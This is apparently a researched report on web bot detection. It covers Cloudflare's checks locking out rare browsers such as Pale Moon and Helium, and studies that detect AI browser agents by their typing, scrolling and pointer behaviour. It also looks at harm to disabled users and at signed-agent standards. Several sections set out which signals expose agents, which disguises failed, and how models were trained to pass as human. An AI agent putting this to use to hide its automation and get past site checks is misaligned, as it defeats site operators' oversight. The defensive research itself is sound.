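Slashdot's *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers* lists three episodes of blocking, dated March 2024, July 2024 and 30 January 2025. Cloudflare fixed the first two within a week, apologised and promised to do better. The third lasted about seven weeks for Pale Moon and longer for some other browsers. Pale Moon's founder, who posts as Moonchild, listed 12 affected browsers, including Waterfox, Falkon, SeaMonkey, LibreWolf and extended-support versions of Firefox, which get security fixes but few new features.

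About a week into the third episode, andyprough (2025) posted in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, a thread on the Pale Moon forum, passing on a report that Cloudflare had repaired the check for an extended-support version of Firefox. Pale Moon users were still stuck in the verification loop. According to posts from February 2025 in the same thread, the check then began to crash Pale Moon, so Moonchild released a new version a few days early to stop the crashes. On 12 February, users reported that the check now froze the whole browser.

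Users were locked out of SteamDB (a database of video games), the software sites SourceForge and Softpedia, the art-subscription site Fanbox and a supermarket's online shop. Hale says they were also locked out of Cloudflare's community forum, the only place where most of them could report the problem. The blocking did not affect everyone. One Slashdot commenter opened SteamDB and SourceForge in Pale Moon without trouble.

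On 17 March, Michael Tremante of Cloudflare, posting as mstremante (2025) in *CloudFlare discussion thread*, named the features that Pale Moon appeared to lack. Three days later, Pale Moon users could get through. Basilisk-Dev (2025) reported in the same thread that Basilisk, a browser built on the same engine, still froze. Cloudflare's exception identified browsers by their User-Agent header and required the version number "128.0", but Basilisk sent "128". Fanbox was reachable again by 3 April, according to a later post in the thread. On the SeaMonkey support list, Mottola (2025), in *cross-site issue*, complained on 31 March that Cloudflare blocked many websites, and another user wrote in late July that the problem seemed unsolved.

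Cloudflare's verification loops returned to Pale Moon on 3 April 2026. A week later, Kand_in_Sky (2026) confirmed in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues* that the browser was getting through again, though slowly. On 20 April, Nuck-TH (2026) reported in *CloudFlare discussion thread* needing many reloads to pass. On 27 April, Moonchild still called the live checks "flaky and slow".

The same kind of failure affected Helium, a privacy-focused browser, in November 2026. Helium slightly alters the pixels of hidden pictures so that trackers cannot use them to recognise the user. Cubbins (2026), in *Helium browser dev recommends per-site exceptions*, traced failures in Cloudflare's Turnstile to this feature. Twelve days later, a Turnstile update broke verification for Helium users who had fingerprinting protection switched on, as Cubbins reported in *Helium browser dev asks Cloudflare for help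 after latest Turnstile update*. The same day, Cloudflare opened a public incident, *Turnstile verification failures* (2026), for users with such protection in general, giving Helium as one example.

### Why a working browser fails

An invisible challenge is meant to catch programs that pretend to be browsers. It has the browser carry out many small operations and compares the results with those of real browsers. If a script calls itself Firefox but cannot draw text in a hidden picture, it is probably not Firefox. But developers of these checks mostly know how the newest versions of the most popular browsers behave, so a rare browser that lacks an operation, or performs it differently, looks the same as an impostor.

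The table shows the mismatches that the developers, users or Cloudflare reported.

| Browser and date | What the check expected | What the browser did |
|---|---|---|
| Pale Moon, March 2025 | A convenience function that converts the measurements of a page element to text | Did not have the function |
| Pale Moon, March 2025 | Text drawn in a newly created frame | Gave an error if the frame had not finished loading |
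| Pale Moon, April 2026 | A field describing the graphics chip's power setting | Left the field out |
| Browsers based on WebKitGTK, May 2026 | Real details of the graphics hardware | Hid the details |
| Helium, November 2026 | Unaltered pixels in a hidden picture | Altered the pixels |

Tremante listed the text-drawing function as missing from Pale Moon, but Moonchild replied that the browser had always had it. Another forum member wrote a short test that created a frame and drew in it immediately, and Pale Moon returned an error. When the test waited for the frame to load, the same function worked. The forum member was guessing at what Cloudflare's disguised code did, but the guess fits the error messages. If the guess is right, Pale Moon failed the check because of when the function was called, and adding a new feature would not have helped.

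Pale Moon failed Cloudflare's check in April 2026 because it lacks a graphics field found only in a draft standard. Its developers follow the finished graphics standard, version 1.0.3, and don't add features from drafts. Firefox has included the field since version 100, and other modern browsers have it too. Tremante had written a year earlier that Cloudflare's checks rely on "well known browser standards", but this check required a field that the finished standard doesn't include.

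Sites can send a browser a Content Security Policy, which limits what code a page may run. Cloudflare's script deliberately breaks these limits and looks for the resulting errors. Moonchild objected that a bot could ignore the limits, so a visitor that obeys them is more likely to be a real browser. Tremante agreed, and said that Cloudflare uses the check partly to recognise legitimate browsers and avoid blocking people. But Pale Moon handled the policies differently from other browsers, and the check helped to block its users.

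An AI agent in its user's own Chrome passes all these tests, because Chrome carries out the operations. Turnstile admitted most of the agents in Fayolle's experiment. Moonchild makes a similar point about scripted bots in an April 2025 post in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, writing that most of the bots in his web logs seem to run on automated copies of Chromium. These checks can therefore block a person using Pale Moon and admit an agent using Chrome while working as designed.

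Moonchild told Cloudflare in April 2026 that its challenge was the only one with severe problems in Pale Moon, and that reCAPTCHA, hCaptcha and Anubis all worked. One reason may be that a visible puzzle, though it takes time, gives people whose browsers look suspicious another way to get in. A user of Sailfish OS, a rare phone operating system, made this point in *Browser is blocked by Akamai and Cloudflare* when Cloudflare moved from CAPTCHAs to Turnstile, and predicted that more sites would become unreachable.

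### Why the vendor may not notice

Lee and Payne report in *Announcing the Cloudflare Browser Developer Program* that Chrome makes up 68.0% of the browsers that encounter Cloudflare's challenges, followed by Safari (8.7%), Firefox (6.3%), Opera (6.2%) and Edge (4.8%). More than 100 other browsers make up the remaining 6%, each with less than 1%.

Suppose a vendor issues 1,000,000 challenges in a day, 700,000 to people and 300,000 to bots. People pass 99% of the time and bots never do. People using a rare browser receive 500 of these challenges, and after an update they fail all 500.

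| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all challenges passed | 69.30% | 69.25% |
| Share of people who pass | 99.00% | 98.93% |
| Share of the rare browser's users who pass | 99% | 0% |

On a live site, the vendor can be sure only of the first row, because it does not know which visitors are people. Bot traffic varies from day to day by far more than a twentieth of a percentage point. Worse, the extra failures look like success, because a failed challenge normally means the system has stopped a bot.

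A vendor could look for the pass-rate collapse in the third row by tracking each browser separately. This works only if the vendor monitors browsers with very few users and can trust the browser name a visitor reports. If bots also claim to be the rare browser, its pass rate is already low and the collapse is harder to see. The vendor could avoid both problems by testing each of its updates in the rare browser. Moonchild asked Cloudflare to do this and thought it might take five minutes.

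A lockout can also shrink the group it affects. Moonchild told Cloudflare that the blocking had reduced Pale Moon's user numbers. The project depends on income from its users' DuckDuckGo searches, so it loses money when people switch browsers to get past a check. As Pale Moon becomes rarer, the next failure is even harder for a vendor to notice.

### Cloudflare's reasons

Cloudflare's policy on browsers has become more specific since 2025, when it promised that a challenge would work in "an up-to-date version of a major browser" and said little about the rest. According to *Supported browsers*, updated on 27 August 2026, Cloudflare gives only limited support to browsers or operating systems that are more than five years old or have had no security update for over two years. It also gives only limited support to heavily modified engines and browsers embedded in other apps. It does not support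 Internet Explorer, automated browsers or tools that cannot run a page's code. It advises site owners to recommend a more current browser to visitors who have trouble.

Pale Moon is updated regularly, but its engine puts it in the limited group. Critics on its forum contrast such lists with Cloudflare's earlier statement that it did not want to rank browsers by legitimacy. If Cloudflare tests only some browsers and blocks whatever fails, it treats people who use the others as less legitimate, even if it doesn't intend to.

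Tremante also pointed out that Cloudflare issues no challenges by default and that customers turn them on, usually because they have a bot problem. Moonchild replied that Cloudflare markets the feature heavily, so many customers will use it. Both are right. A site owner chooses to challenge visitors but doesn't control what the challenge tests, and probably doesn't know that it fails in Pale Moon.

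Cloudflare keeps most of the tests secret. In *Captcha loop*, an old thread on the company's community forum, an employee explains that giving a specific reason for distrusting an address could help "unscrupulous parties" find weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to browser checks, since a full list would tell bot makers what to imitate. But when the dispute became public, Cloudflare decided it could name the two functions Pale Moon appeared to lack without any security risk, so it could probably have told the developers weeks earlier.

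Making exceptions can also create problems. Tremante offered to suspend the security-policy checks for Pale Moon if its developers set a date for adding the missing features. He warned that bot makers would probably start using Pale Moon's name, and that Cloudflare might need to monitor traffic that used it. Moonchild refused to promise a date because he didn't know how hard the work would be, and he objected to making access conditional on one. Cloudflare nevertheless let the browser through three days later.

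The non-disclosure agreement caused more bitterness than any technical question. Cloudflare sent Moonchild its standard agreement, which it had already signed. Tremante said the company had shared it only for review, to save time, and hoped not to need it. But the accompanying message, which Moonchild quoted, asked him to "review and sign the document". A broad agreement is awkward for a project whose code is public. Moonchild later told Cloudflare that a secret arrangement could not work for Pale Moon, because bot developers would copy it from the browser's source code.

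### The Browser Developer Program

In August 2025 Cloudflare started its Browser Developer Program, which is free and open to browser projects of any size. According to Lee and Payne, members get a direct channel to the team responsible, a private forum, advance notice of some changes and, where it applies, automatic testing of their browser with each release. Members sign an agreement and accept a code of conduct. Moonchild had seen the terms before the launch. He wrote in *CloudFlare*, a status thread on the Pale Moon forum, that representatives of browsers other than Pale Moon would have to sign a narrow non-disclosure agreement, which he considered reasonable.

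Contact between Cloudflare and Pale Moon produced some results before the launch. Cloudflare built a public test page that made no exception for Pale Moon, and by mid-2025 development versions of the browser passed it. In November 2025 Moonchild reported in the *CloudFlare discussion thread* that Cloudflare's checks worked as they should. He declined Cloudflare's request to switch on a function that precisely measures the timing of page events, because it could help trackers identify users.

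Five months later an update broke the checks again, which early notice and testing should have prevented. When Moonchild met Cloudflare's staff on 21 April 2026, he found that the people responsible had changed, and he had to explain the history from the start. He thought this was why communication had broken down. Cloudflare had ended the failure earlier that month by making another exception on live sites, but the test page still failed, so the underlying mismatch remained.

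Moonchild also wrote that he had seen no browser but Pale Moon join the program, but this is weak evidence because, by his own description, members can see only a general forum and the one for their own browser. The Helium failures are stronger evidence, whether or not Helium belongs to the program, because an update again reached live sites before anyone had fixed the conflict.

Cloudflare's response times have improved. It took about seven weeks to let Pale Moon through in 2025 and one week in April 2026, and it announced the Helium problem as an incident the day it was reported. It has not fully met another of the program's aims, publishing clear requirements for browsers. *Supported browsers* describes the kinds of browser that may have trouble but does not list the functions a browser needs.

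### Privacy tools, script blockers and rare systems

Other people face the same checks because of a privacy feature, an extension or an operating system. Since late May 2026, Turnstile has been stuck in a loop in browsers based on WebKitGTK, a Linux version of the engine in Apple's Safari, according to hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026). These browsers hide details of the graphics hardware, and Cloudflare's test page reported them as false. Cloudflare explained that blocking or randomising a fingerprint can "make your browser look like a bot trying to hide its identity".

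hacktivis.me concludes that Cloudflare can only want these details for tracking. That does not follow, because the details also help to expose a bot that lies about its computer. The complaint about access is stronger, since a person cannot easily switch this protection off in WebKit. Firefox 145 passed the same test page, even with its stronger fingerprinting protection on, so privacy features do not always lead to a block. The results also change over time. In April 2025 andyprough had found that a WebKitGTK browser passed without difficulty.

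Extensions that block scripts can stop a challenge from running. In *Passing Cloudflare turnstyle challenge requires "Disable restrictions for this tab"*, a Firefox user with the NoScript extension had already allowed everything it listed, but passed only after turning off its restrictions for the whole tab. *Supported browsers* lists ad blockers, script blockers and fingerprinting protection as things that can interfere, and suggests temporarily disabling extensions.

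Some people use browsers that run no scripts. andyprough, a member of the Pale Moon forum, could once spend two weeks at a time with only a text-based browser, a feed reader and email, but now considers this nearly impossible. Another member described going back to a CD edition of *Encyclopædia Britannica* as websites became harder to reach. Such users are few, and a site that relies on invisible challenges cannot recognise them as people.

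Rare operating systems cause trouble with more than one vendor, as the Sailfish OS thread's title indicates. Even a mainstream browser can fail on a less common system. In *Cloudflare security verification is utterly broken in Firefox for Linux*, a Firefox user on MX Linux described an endless loop, but nobody replied, so the cause could have been specific to that computer.

Old devices are a larger group, but there is less evidence about them. Cloudflare's limits cover any phone or computer whose operating system has gone two years without a security update, so following the advice to upgrade may mean buying a new device. Even a current browser may not help. Moonchild reported that mainstream browsers also failed the check when graphics acceleration was unavailable. Lee and Payne mention other environments that can differ from those a check is designed for, such as browsers inside social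 media apps, games consoles, classroom displays and home appliances.

### What a blocked person can do

The quickest remedy is to use another browser or turn off the protection that triggers the failure. Helium's developer recommended exceptions for individual sites while working on a fix. This gets the person in, but they give up a browser they prefer or a privacy feature they chose. It also hides the error, because the vendor then sees a successful visit from Chrome.

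A site's owner can change its rules to admit a blocked browser, as SourceForge and Softpedia did for Pale Moon in February 2025. Among smaller sites, one never answered, another replied that it could do nothing for the moment, and the sole operator of a third did not know how to admit Pale Moon without turning the check off altogether. He asked Cloudflare for help, and its stated response time was three days. Some of the necessary controls may also require a paid plan. Users can have trouble reaching an owner at all, since the contact details may be behind the check. Pale Moon's release notes warned users that they might need a Chromium-based browser just to report the problem.

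Complaints to Cloudflare have usually worked only when many people complained at once. Liam Proven of *The Register*, quoted in *Cloudflare Blocking Privacy Focused Users From Accessing Third-Party Websites*, found that Cloudflare's support serves corporate customers and that everyone else has only the community forums. In *Locked threads without a solution*, about an earlier episode, a Pale Moon user reported two unanswered support tickets. A volunteer on that forum tested the browser and agreed that having a different engine was no valid reason to fail the check, but could only pass the matter on. In April 2026, Kand_in_Sky found that sending feedback from the challenge did not work in Pale Moon, even after the check itself was working again.

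In spring 2025, users could send Cloudflare's staff the identification number of a failed check, and the company investigated several sites as a result. This channel depended on Moonchild's contacts, which most people don't have.

None of these routes lets blocked visitors appeal to someone who must review the block and give a decision. The employee in *Captcha loop* wrote that Cloudflare had considered letting visitors request a temporary improvement in their address's reputation. This would not have helped Pale Moon's users, because their browser was the problem, not their address. *Supported browsers* directs site owners to further troubleshooting advice but offers blocked visitors no review.

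### No public error rate

No vendor has published what share of people with unusual browsers its challenges wrongly block. Cloudflare shows site owners how often visitors solve its challenges, but that rate includes both people and bots. Complaint counts don't measure this share either, because some people give up without complaining and a few determined users complain many times. Smaller browsers account for 6% of Cloudflare's challenge traffic, but that figure isn't an error rate, since many of those browsers pass.

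The nearest measurement in the research is the test of privacy tools by Venugopalan and colleagues, which covered no rare engines.

Browser lockouts would not be difficult to measure directly. Volunteers could open the same few hundred protected sites by hand in Chrome and in a dozen rare browsers, from the same home connection, and count the sites that admit only Chrome. They would need to repeat the test after each major update. Pale Moon passed Cloudflare's test page in November 2025 and failed it in April 2026, so a single test could have shown either no problem or a complete lockout, depending on the date.

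## Mouse, typing and scrolling

A local agent in its user's own Chrome shares that user's IP address, headers and browser fingerprint, and it passes the invisible checks that lock out people with rare browsers. But it still has to type, scroll and click, and current agents do these in ways that few people do. Behavioural signals are therefore the best evidence a site has today for recognising a local agent, though they can also count against people who use a computer without a mouse.

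### How agents type, scroll and click

Wang and colleagues recorded the keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movements of their seven agents and 56 students on the test website. A model trained only on these signals had an average F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1 across its eight classes. A model that also used the browser properties made no mistakes on the test runs.

The agents differed from the students, and from one another, in how they filled in text fields.

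| Agent | How it enters text | Average time a key stays down | Average gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud agent | Pastes with a keyboard shortcut | – | – |
| Atlas | Pastes | – | – |
| Comet | Pastes | – | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Inserts the text directly, but types if told to | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Types | 52.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Browser Use | Types | 10.2 ms | 5.3 ms |
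| Skyvern | Types short text, inserts most of a long text | 11.3 ms | 9.5 ms |

Manus pressed a key about every 54 milliseconds, Skyvern every 21 and Browser Use every 16. A person typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds. The students' timing also varied much more than any agent's, and they often pressed the next key before letting go of the last. Another clue was that ChatGPT's agent pasted with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

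Corrections were less useful as evidence because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did. Manus pressed it before filling in a field, probably to clear it, while Skyvern typed whole entries, deleted them and typed them again.

All seven agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests they used the page's underlying structure to find it. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT's agent moved in several shorter steps, as software would if it looked at a new screenshot after each one. The students generally scrolled for longer and covered more of the page, although ChatGPT's agent scrolled further than they did on average.

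Pointer movement separated people from agents most clearly. Students' pointers made a continuous stream of small movements that curved on the way to a button. The agents' pointers appeared at the target with no movement between clicks, and the click followed immediately.

The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent the same agents to the site. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. The free controls mainly target known AI crawlers and assistants, so this test does not show how well Cloudflare's paid detection would have worked.

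### How far the result extends

The near-perfect score came from tasks the model had been trained on. Wang and colleagues then trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour alone | F1, behaviour and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Booking a flight | 0.63 | 0.97 |

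The behavioural scores fell because each task calls for different actions. Booking a flight means using date pickers and filling in many short fields, while using a forum means scrolling through long pages and typing one long reply. A detector trained on a shop's checkout may therefore do much worse on a bank's transfer page.

The drop may exaggerate the problem because the scores cover eight classes. Mistaking Claude for Atlas counted as an error, even though either label would correctly tell a site that an agent was present. The scores do not show how many errors involved people.

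The recovery in the last column may also be exaggerated, because the fingerprints partly identified the researchers' own computers. The scores for behaviour alone are the safer guide to how well this method would recognise local agents.

Detection also takes time. The model's accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes of behaviour, or one minute when it also had the fingerprint. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site relying on behaviour alone would often have to act on less evidence or wait until the agent was leaving.

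The test was also too small to measure rare errors well. It included about 109 of the 546 human runs, and a perfect result on that many is compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as 2.7%. At an agent base rate of 0.2%, that rate would mean more than a dozen people wrongly flagged for every agent caught. The participants were all undergraduates at one university, who probably use computers in more similar ways than the general public does.

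### Detectors that had never seen an agent

In July 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and a company called Kontext published *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome to do ten web tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia. They trained four detectors to tell people from scripted bots, with no agent sessions in the training data, then tested the detectors on the Claude sessions.

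| Detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) | 34.5% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | 0% |

These detectors had only two labels and had to assign one to every agent session. If an agent resembled neither group, its label depended on which side of the decision boundary its measurements happened to fall. XGBoost classified every agent correctly, but only by relying on the brittle clues described earlier, such as missing scroll events.

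The researchers then added agent sessions to the training data under a third label. Three kinds of model, each trained ten times on different samples, labelled every agent session correctly. The high miss rates in the table therefore came from training the detectors without agent sessions. A detector with only two labels, human and bot, could also learn to catch agents if its trainers labelled them as bots, but the site could not treat a shopping assistant differently from a password-guessing script.

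Two of the 17 measurements were enough to detect the agents: how often the pointer reported movement and how much the length of clicks varied. An agent waits while the language model decides what to do, then carries out several actions quickly. The researchers had expected this rhythm to reveal agents and designed four measurements to capture it, but they could drop all four without missing an agent.

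A person using a mouse sends the browser a dense stream of small movements, and their clicks vary in length. The automation interface in this test sent few or no movements, no scroll-wheel turns, and clicks of nearly constant length. The researchers also disguised the agent's pointer movements in four ways, the last of which replayed recordings of real people. The detector still caught all 1,274 disguised sessions, because the disguises changed the pointer's path but not the interface's other traits.

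The study has several weaknesses. The researchers simulated the 5,000 scripted bots from statistical descriptions of how bots behave. All the agent sessions came from one language model and one automation interface. The human data came from public mouse recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, so it included no typing or scrolling. The detector might therefore have learned only that people don't type, but it still caught every agent when the researchers removed the typing and scrolling measurements.

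That check does not address the data's lack of people who barely move the mouse. People have to move the mouse to solve a CAPTCHA with it, but someone reading a long article may move the pointer only twice. This gap matters because nearly all the measurements left after the check were about the mouse.

The models with three labels mislabelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions, always as scripted bots and never as agents. A site that blocks bots would still turn these people away. The rate could be higher or lower with real bots, because the researchers deliberately made some of the simulated bots resemble people.

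### How long the signal may last

The signal comes from the automation interface, so developers can change it without changing the language model. Claude for Chrome normally inserts text without typing, but it switched to keystrokes in the forum task, where Wang and colleagues told the agents to type and avoid pasting. It still typed far too fast for a person, but one instruction had removed a feature that a detector might have relied on.

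Developers may also have reasons to change these habits that are unrelated to detection. Wang and colleagues left drag-and-drop out of their tasks because some of the agents could not do it. Some menus also open only when the pointer passes over them. An agent that learns to handle such pages has to make more of the pointer movements a person makes. Providers update their software for all users at once, so a single update could remove a signal that a detector relies on.

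Some agents act through the operating system instead of the browser's automation interface, so the browser receives input much as it would from a physical mouse. The Munich researchers expect that these agents would probably escape their detector, and name them as the priority for future tests. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, calls them "the trickiest" kind of local agent.

Two findings suggest that the signal will not vanish quickly. The detector still caught every agent after the Munich researchers removed one of its most useful measurements, because the signal showed up in many measurements at once. A developer would therefore have to change several of an agent's behaviors together to hide it. Fayolle also found that some agents' hiding features made them easier to detect.

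Arkose Labs argues that agents will also stay recognisable by their timing. It says an agent's cycle of screenshot, decision and click produces timing that no person shows and that is "baked into how these models work". Akamai reports such timing in its own data, where agents often left gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events. Its detector is a transformer that treats mouse events rather like words in a sentence. Akamai chose this design because agents produce so few events, and the order, rhythm and pauses of a short sequence can reveal a good deal even when each event reveals little.

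This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Munich result. The researchers could drop measurements of pauses because other measurements already caught every agent, which doesn't show that pauses carry no information. Pauses might matter more once the interface no longer reveals agents. How much more is uncertain, because people also pause for two or three seconds to read, and a faster model would shorten an agent's pauses.

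### Whether people leave traces that software cannot copy

Roundtable, the company behind the Proof of Human detector, argues that continuously imitating the effects of human movement, attention and memory would cost fraudsters more than it is worth. A person's hand overshoots a button and corrects itself, and limits on attention and memory shape every choice a person makes. In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, people name the colour in which a word appears. They slow down when the word "BLUE" appears in green, because reading it is automatic. Software has no such difficulty, and Roundtable says that "scaling AI will only widen this gap".

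The best evidence for the claim comes from *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four researchers work for Roundtable, and the fourth is at Princeton. They gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to people recruited online and kept the results of 97. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each completed the set 50 times in the same browser pages.

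On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers trained a classifier for each task on how each participant had worked, for example whether they repeated a choice that had been rewarded. On those 13 tasks, it rated a randomly chosen AI run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person's 88% of the time, on average. A classifier given only the final scores did so 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

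An 88% result is strong for psychology but weak for screening website visitors. If the suspicion scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a detector of that quality would catch only about a quarter of agents when set to wrongly flag 1% of people. Combining four such tasks would raise the share caught to about 84% if their results were independent, which they probably are not, and could take a visitor up to four minutes.

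Rmus and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to pass as human. They trained open models of five sizes on three tasks that they could present as text. One method trained a model to predict people's individual choices. The other also trained it directly to match people on the behavioural measurements that the classifier used. They compared both methods with Centaur, an existing model trained on 10.7 million human decisions from psychology experiments.

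| Model | Passed as human, on the measurements used in training | On other measurements of the same task | On a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the measurements | 66% (45% to 90.5%) | 39% (22% to 59%) | 20% (10% to 31%) |
| Trained on individual choices | 42% (27.5% to 52.5%) | 34% (13% to 52%) | 17% (11% to 26%) |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | Not tested |

The figures are averages, with the range across model sizes in brackets. The ordinary commercial models passed in at most 20% of runs, so training on one task gave almost no advantage on another. One suggested defence is that a site could keep inventing new tasks so that imitators cannot practise them in advance.

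The result supports Roundtable's claim only while the imitator does not know what the detector measures. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* acknowledges this, and adds that nobody knows yet whether the method will work on future systems. A site that relies on typing, scrolling and pointer movement can't keep what it measures secret for long, because every detector of this kind measures the same few actions and any developer can study them.

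The three tasks also tested choices, such as which deck of cards to draw from, not hand movements. In the Munich study, the researchers replayed recordings of real hand movements, including overshoots and corrections, and the agent followed those paths. The detector still caught the agent, but through the interface. Measurements of the path's shape were among the first that the researchers could drop.

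Roundtable's argument about cost also depends on who is imitating people. A fraudster may not think it worthwhile to imitate a person's hand movements perfectly, but a company that builds an agent for millions of users pays for the work only once. But a company with a reputation to protect has more to lose if it is caught disguising its agent.

Detectors that define human behaviour more narrowly can exclude more people. A colour-blind visitor, for example, would do badly on the Stroop task. The study's 97 participants came from a single recruitment site, and it does not show how people with disabilities would score.

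### People whose visits look automated

Akamai's model wrongly flagged some people, most of whom had clicked one link and left. The company calls them "genuine edge cases, not artifacts" and expects more training data and better use of timing to correct many of these errors. That seems likely for visits with several clicks, but a visit with one click has few pauses to measure, and some people and agents will produce the same record.

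Other people produce such records on every visit because of how they use a computer. The table compares the behaviour of common tools with that of agents in the studies above.

| What the person uses | What the page is likely to record | Similar behaviour in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard alone | No pointer movement, and jumps from one link or field to the next | All seven agents clicked without moving the pointer between clicks, and Skyvern and Manus jumped to elements |
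| Screen reader, which reads the page aloud | Links that open with no pointer movement | All seven agents |
| Voice control | Whole phrases that appear at once | ChatGPT's agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text |
| Switch device, with which a person selects items as the computer steps through them | Even pauses, each followed by one action | Akamai's agents paused for two to three seconds |
| Password manager | Text that appears in a login form with no keystrokes | Claude for Chrome inserted text directly |

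These resemblances follow from how the tools work. None of the studies tested the tools, so the table has no error rates. Phone users also tap without moving a pointer first, and predictive keyboards insert whole words, so a site needs a separate standard for phones.

Many of these people would still be distinguishable from agents. Someone who uses only a keyboard still types a delivery address with human timing, for example. But a detector's training data has to include such people. The Munich detectors sorted agents almost arbitrarily because their training data contained no agents, and a detector trained on students with mice may do the same with screen reader users. Both measurements that the Munich researchers recommend to website operators come from the mouse, so neither is available for a person who uses only a keyboard.

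Two experiments at the University of Padua tested detection on people with visual impairments. The first, *Are CAPTCHAs preventing robotic intrusion or accessibility for impaired users?* (Berton, Gaggi and colleagues, 2020), had 352 participants, 177 of them visually impaired. Each filled in a ten-page questionnaire with a CAPTCHA or an invisible check on every page, and could move on after three failures.

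Four of the pages used reCAPTCHA v3. Relatively few visually impaired respondents failed on the two pages with one or two questions. About 40% failed on a page with four questions, the highest failure rate in the questionnaire, and failures rose again on the last page, which also had four. Respondents without impairments failed less often and showed no such pattern. The researchers think that each extra question gave the system more keyboard use to analyse, which made it more likely to classify visually impaired respondents as bots. If they are right, longer observation led to more errors for this group.

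Age may explain part of the difference. About 53% of the visually impaired respondents were 46 or older, compared with 15% of the others, and older people may also use a mouse or keyboard differently. The visually impaired respondents also abandoned the questionnaire more often, at 27.1% compared with 14.9% of the others.

*A study on Accessibility of Google ReCAPTCHA Systems* (Gaggi, 2022), the follow-up study, reached the opposite conclusion about reCAPTCHA v3. It tested 479 people, including 194 with visual impairments, and 99.42% passed v3, with no clear difference between the groups. Everyone who passed scored 0.9, against a threshold of 0.5. Google had probably improved the system, though the new study, unlike the earlier one, also included phone users.

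Visually impaired people still had more trouble than others with the older checkbox version, in which the visitor ticks "I'm not a robot". On one page, they failed an average of 0.31 times each, compared with 0.12 for others. Gaggi found that the checkbox favoured mouse users and gave keyboard users a puzzle more often.

The 2022 result shows that an invisible score need not discriminate against blind people. But the experiment included no bots, so it did not test whether the system could block them, and a system that admits everyone would also have wrongly blocked no one. The experiment also predates the agents that detectors now try to catch. Google may have changed reCAPTCHA v3 since then, and only a new test with disabled people could show whether the old errors have come back.

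W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, also reports wide agreement that navigating by keyboard no longer gets people past the checkbox, although W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly succeeded. People who fail the checkbox get a traditional puzzle. Some who ask for the audio version are told that their computer may be sending automated queries, and they cannot continue.

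Each site decides what to do with visitors who get a low score from an invisible check. According to W3C, Google suggests a second step that suits the site, such as a code sent to the visitor's phone. Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* says that many sites instead send low scorers to the older puzzles, and that people who use assistive technology are especially likely to end up there. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product and gives no data for this. If this is right, blind people are being sent to a picture puzzle because the check mistook the way they navigate for a bot's. The Luxembourg government page *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the web's worst accessibility problem.

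A site might try to recognise assistive technology and exempt its users, which is technically plausible. In a 2017 discussion on the mailing list of WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, one specialist wrote that screen readers, speech recognition and keyboard-only use each leave recognisable patterns of events. But an agent could produce the same patterns and get the same exemption. The site would also be inferring that a visitor has a disability, which W3C notes people are generally reluctant to disclose online.

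### When a visitor only reads

Behavioural detection depends on visitors scrolling, typing or clicking. Wang and colleagues measured time from the first recorded event, so the one to three minutes they report exclude any time before that. A person who opens a short article, reads it and closes the tab may leave no events, and an agent that reads the page's text directly has no need to scroll either. Behaviour cannot distinguish these two visits, so the detector has to guess or rely on the address and fingerprint.

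The time needed to collect behavioural signals matters most to publishers, whose visitors mainly read. By the time a reader has scrolled far enough to be judged, the server has usually already sent the article. A shop or a bank can collect signals while the visitor fills in a form, then decide whether to allow the action it wants to protect, such as a payment.

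## Asking visitors to prove who they are

A site can ask visitors for proof instead of guessing what they are. An agent can prove which operator runs it, and a person can prove that they have an approved phone, a good record or a verified identity. This helps when a visitor's behaviour doesn't show whether they are a person or an agent, such as when they only read an article. But an agent's operator can choose not to identify it, and an agent in its user's own browser can usually present whatever proof the user holds.

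### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signed agents, whose requests carry a cryptographic signature. A private key creates the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the five-step process.

1. The agent's operator creates the keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own website.
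2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting and the web address of the operator's key. The signature also covers its own creation and expiry times.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the web address of the key.
4. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key from that address (unless it already has a copy) and checks the signature.
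5. The site applies its own rule for that operator, which may be to admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

Any program can write "Manus" in its User-Agent header, but an impostor cannot produce a valid signature because it lacks the private key. The signature works from any network address, so an agent can share an address with strangers without being judged by their behavior.

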